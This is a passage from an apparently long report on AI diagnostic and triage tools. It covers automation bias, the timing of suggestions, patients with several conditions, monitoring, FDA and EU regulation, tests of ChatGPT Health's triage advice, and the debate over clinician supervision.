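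When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so matching a wrong suggestion is not always automation bias. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to be a concern.

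This study is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen in a clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not allow the doctors to look anything up, so the comparison was with doctors who had no other help. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so newer models might make fewer errors.

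Less experienced doctors may gain the most from language models, but they may also be more likely to accept wrong suggestions. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased answers greatly reduced the gain. In Harada's experiment, interns accepted only wrong suggestions in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for fully trained physicians.

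In these experiments doctors tended to trust the system too much, but in Kenya the officers often didn't use good advice. The doctors saw a suggestion when their only task was to make a diagnosis, while the Kenyan officers, who might see five or six patients an hour, received an alert about a possible problem with something they had already written.

### When the advice arrives

Doctors form their first ideas within seconds of meeting a patient, and those ideas affect what they ask and how they interpret the answers. If advice comes later, they have to reconsider an opinion they have already partly formed.

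Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested this with 297 British family doctors, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group received no help. Another saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses before asking any questions. A third gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of diseases their questions had not ruled out.

The doctors who saw the list early diagnosed 69% of patients correctly, compared with 63% for those without help, a statistically significant difference. Those who saw it late diagnosed 65% correctly, which was not significantly better than no help. Doctors seldom changed their minds enough for the late list to matter, even though it was tailored to what each doctor had asked and so should have been more useful. The gap between early and late advice was only four points, so the evidence that early advice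 is better than late advice is weaker than the evidence that it is better than no advice.

The early list did not make the doctors ask more questions or take longer. It may have worked by changing how they interpreted the answers. The researchers had built the lists with DXplain and checked that the correct diagnosis was always on them, so the experiment shows the benefit of a list that includes it. A list that leaves out the right disease would also influence the doctor's thinking from the start.

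The value of an early list depends on how often it includes the correct diagnosis. In Harada's experiment, physicians gained 11.4 points when it did and lost 7.9 when it did not. If those figures were exact, a list would help on balance if it included the correct diagnosis more than about 41% of the time. Programs such as Isabel do much better than that on vignettes. But a patient with two diseases needs both on the list. If each has an 80% chance of appearing, independently of the other, both will appear only 64% of the time.

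In DDx-BRO, doctors received Isabel's list after they had taken the history and examined the patient. Hautz and colleagues cite a vignette study in which Isabel helped more when doctors used it early, and they leave open whether the timing in DDx-BRO was early enough. The tool in Kenya also came late in the process, because it could check only what the officer had already typed.

Doctors may not consult a system that gives advice only on request. Kostopoulou and colleagues mention a trial of Isabel in which junior doctors in children's clinics looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. Kostopoulou's team proposes showing suggestions automatically, based on the patient's record and reason for the visit. For the woman, this could suggest heart failure and a lung clot before the doctor asks the first question. But the record would also show her COPD, and a system that gave it too much weight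 could mislead the doctor in the same way as an arrival note that mentions heart failure.

### Patients with several conditions

Neither DDx-BRO nor the Penda trial reported whether the system worked better or worse for patients with more conditions. Hautz and colleagues adjusted their results for each patient's score on the Charlson index, which counts serious long-term illnesses and gives more weight to the worst. This makes the comparison between the two groups fairer, but it does not show whether Isabel helped sicker patients more or less. The only subgroups they compared were men and women.

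Agweyu and colleagues compared patients by age, time of visit, and whether they had one of the conditions the trial tracked, such as high blood pressure. They could also have compared patients by how many types of diagnosis each received, since they recorded several types for many patients. On average, each patient's diagnoses fell into 2.4 of the ten categories used, although a single illness such as an ear infection could count in two.

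The experiment with family doctors included one patient with two diseases, COPD and a narrowed aortic valve. A doctor could easily have diagnosed this patient with COPD alone. Kostopoulou and colleagues report accuracy by case difficulty, but not separately for this patient.

The woman would not have qualified for DDx-BRO, because breathlessness was not one of the complaints it covered. The researchers left it out because doctors already have well-defined steps for investigating it. They also excluded patients who came in because a known condition had got worse, which ruled out many people with long-term illnesses. In the Penda trial, only 1.5% of patients were over 55.

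Even if Hautz and colleagues had compared patients by their number of illnesses, they would probably have learned little. Only 144 of their patients scored 5 or more on the Charlson index. If 18% of those 144 had one of the four outcomes, as in the whole trial, that would be about 26 people, too few to tell whether Isabel had helped.

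## What limits and checks does safe use call for?

Developers should state which diseases and patients a system covers, report its results separately for patients with several conditions, and keep checking the system after release. Hospitals should also test it on their own patients. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from systems that failed without them, rather than from trials of the safeguards. US and European rules include some of these safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether a clinician must always check the output.

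### A stated scope

A scope statement lists the diseases a system covers, the patients its developers tested it on and the patients they excluded. Without one, users cannot tell when a patient falls outside the system's scope, as happened when the skin-cancer programs were given unfamiliar images.

The patients a study excluded matter as much as the list of diseases. The Swiss trial of Isabel left out patients whose known illness had got worse, and the Boston clinic study accepted only patients with a single main complaint. Both choices were reasonable, but a doctor should know about them before using either system for the 74-year-old woman with COPD, heart failure and pneumonia.

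Suppose the developers of a breathlessness program stated that it covers pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, that it does not assess lung clots, and that they tested it only on patients who had just one of the three diseases. The woman's doctor would learn that the absence of a clot from the program's suggestions is not evidence against one, and that nobody knows how well the program works for patients with two diseases at once. Software that can read the medical record could also warn the doctor when a patient falls outside the tested group.

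### Results by number of conditions

A system's average score depends on how many test patients had more than one disease. Suppose a system matched the best exact-set scores in CLIMB, which were 76.5% for patients with one condition and 23% for patients with two. If one test patient in ten had two conditions, it would average 71%. Among breathless patients like those in the Paris study, 47% of whom had several diagnoses, it would average about 51%. That estimate is generous, because it treats everyone with several diagnoses as having only two.

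Developers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for patients with one, two, three, and four or more conditions. This takes a fairly large study. If the true rate in a group is about 25%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 290 patients, or roughly 1,150 for all four groups. The whole Isabel trial had only slightly more.

Developers should still report top-k accuracy, along with exact-set recovery. They should also report how many true diseases the system missed per patient and how many wrong ones it added, since these counts are simpler and closer to the harm a patient might suffer. For the differential, they should report how often the list included the alternatives that are too dangerous to miss.

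All of these measures need a reference answer that records every disease the patient has. The expert panel in Paris and the systematic screening in Malawi produced such answers, but billing codes and single discharge diagnoses don't provide them. Producing them is expensive, which probably explains why so few developers do it.

### Local testing and monitoring

Outside tests found Epic's first sepsis model less accurate than Epic had reported, and the improved second version still performed better at some health systems than at others. A hospital can check how well a system performs on its own patients by first running it without showing staff the output, as Dutta and colleagues did, and comparing that output with what doctors later conclude. Staff who see a suggestion may write it into the record, which would make the system appear to have been right.

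Checks also have to continue after adoption, because both patients and software change. If a hospital buys a tool built on another company's language model, that company may later change the model. The tool's average score could then rise even as its performance on patients with several diseases falls.

A hospital would be slow to detect such a fall from everyday cases. Suppose an update raises the share of patients whose second disease the system misses from 30% to 40%. The hospital would need to check about 350 patients with two diseases before the update and 350 after it to have a good chance of noticing. At 20 such patients a week, the checks after each update would take about four months. Rerunning a fixed set of multi-disease cases before switching to the new version would be much faster, though it would not detect changes in the hospital's own patients.

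### US rules on decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current text dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. It is not legally binding. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

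- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about a patient and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

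Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, only software that offered a list of options could qualify. Critics said this forced developers to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one answer, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Under the January revision, a specific diagnosis still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

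| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
| --- | --- |
| Gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
| Gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable" | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis | Device |
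| Lists possible diagnoses from an image | Device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | Device, though the FDA does not enforce the rules for some software |

The guidance does not set a threshold for "highly improbable". A program that answered only "heart failure" when the woman arrived should not qualify, because pneumonia and a lung clot are still plausible. But the wording covers alternative diagnoses and not coexisting ones. Once an ultrasound had confirmed heart failure, a developer could argue that no other main diagnosis was likely and show only heart failure, even though the woman also has pneumonia. A list of four diseases would not solve this either, because it qualifies whether or not it shows which of them she has.

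Time-critical software fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", but in its examples, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can avoid enforcement, while similar software for acute back pain after an injury is a device. By analogy, a program for breathless patients in an emergency department would probably be a device, while the same program in a clinic for long-term breathlessness might not be.

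The FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the data behind the software and the validation results, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely, so that clinicians can review the basis for the software's output. It also recommends that the output identify missing inputs, which would help a doctor notice that nobody had taken the woman's temperature. These recommendations come close to a scope statement but do not mention reporting results by number of conditions. The "untested" groups could, however, include patients with several diseases.

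The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice a mistake, but the evidence is discouraging. In the Michigan experiment, explanations barely helped clinicians spot a biased model, and in the blood-cancer study, good written reasoning was no guide to a correct diagnosis. The FDA does not review software that meets the criteria before it reaches clinicians, so the agency does not check whether the developer's description is complete.

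### Proposals for generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework that rates risk by how far the software directs or acts and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A list of diagnoses for the woman would rank low on the first measure, but leaving a lung clot off that list would rank high on the second.

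The paper also raises the question of whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before release if manufacturers monitored their products closely afterwards. This would be risky for systems that miss second diseases unless manufacturers also checked for those diseases, because return visits and changed diagnoses reveal only some of them. The FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for testing the finished product, even when another company supplies the language model, and it asks how manufacturers should detect changes to that model.

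The paper does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, unless a wrong decision could cause serious harm (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). An independent body must assess software in all three classes before it goes on sale. Some products certified under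 the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if their makers meet certain conditions.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds further duties for AI software that is a medical device needing independent assessment, which it treats as high-risk. Manufacturers must use suitably representative data, describe the system's performance, including for specific groups where appropriate, and monitor it after release. They must also design it so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer's deadline depends on whether that amendment is in force.

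Neither law sets a specific test for patients with several diseases. Assessors could ask for one, since both laws require evidence that a product works for its intended patients, many of whom are old and have several conditions.

### ChatGPT Health without a clinician

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would send people to the right level of care. They wrote 60 vignettes and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which produced 960 responses. Each response had to recommend one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

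ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign but gave it too little weight, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The 52% figure covers only two illnesses, with all 64 responses coming from one scenario of asthma and one of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but struggle when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

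Irrelevant reassuring information may also make the system's responses less safe. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a message offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it added normal blood test results, which do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that the test itself caused some of the errors. It forced the model to pick a letter and forbade it from asking questions, unlike a normal conversation. They gave the same four emergency vignettes to six other models in different formats:

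| Format | Emergency responses under-triaged |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |

All the under-triaged prose answers told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department. Many also told patients to seek emergency care if they noticed certain signs. The reply shows that the error rate depends heavily on the format, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the researchers could not test the product, which was unavailable in their region. Same-day care could also be too late for someone with worsening asthma, and conditional advice works only if the patient checks for the right signs.

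Later tests of other chatbots found lower but still worrying rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions and reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, based on only 50 such cases per model. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots made 23 under-triage errors and stated high confidence in every one, so their confidence ratings could not have warned a patient.

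None of these tests varied the number of diseases a patient had. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer tools may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

### The dispute over supervision

Rao and colleagues argue that the most responsible use of language models today is for narrow, low-uncertainty tasks under a clinician's supervision. Their best argument is that the models are weakest at differentials, where mistakes are hardest to see. A patient or a hurried doctor can question a strange diagnosis, but nothing prompts them to look for one that is missing. A model's strong performance on final diagnoses could therefore lead people to trust its differentials too much.

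The opposing argument is that patients also suffer when nobody offers a second opinion. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools, though its members include companies that make them. The clinical evidence gives the argument more weight. Doctors also misdiagnose patients, and o1 did better than two internists at triage. At the Kenyan clinics, where an alert led to the discovery of a baby's heart defect, patients would often get no second opinion without the software.

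Limiting the models to low-uncertainty tasks would also exclude the patients who most need another opinion. A reminder about heart failure or a lung clot could help the woman because her case is uncertain. However, the trials have not yet shown that such reminders clearly improve patients' health, and a clinician's supervision is a limited safeguard because clinicians accept some wrong suggestions and ignore many good ones.

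The two sides disagree less about supervised use than their conclusions suggest. A hospital could let a system add diagnoses to a doctor's list but never remove one, because the systems are better at suggesting diseases than at ruling them out. The doctor would need to write the list before seeing the system's, so that its suggestions could not displace the doctor's own. However, British family doctors seemed to gain less from suggestions that came late. For the woman, the system could add heart failure to a list that began with pneumonia, but only a test could rule out the lung clot.
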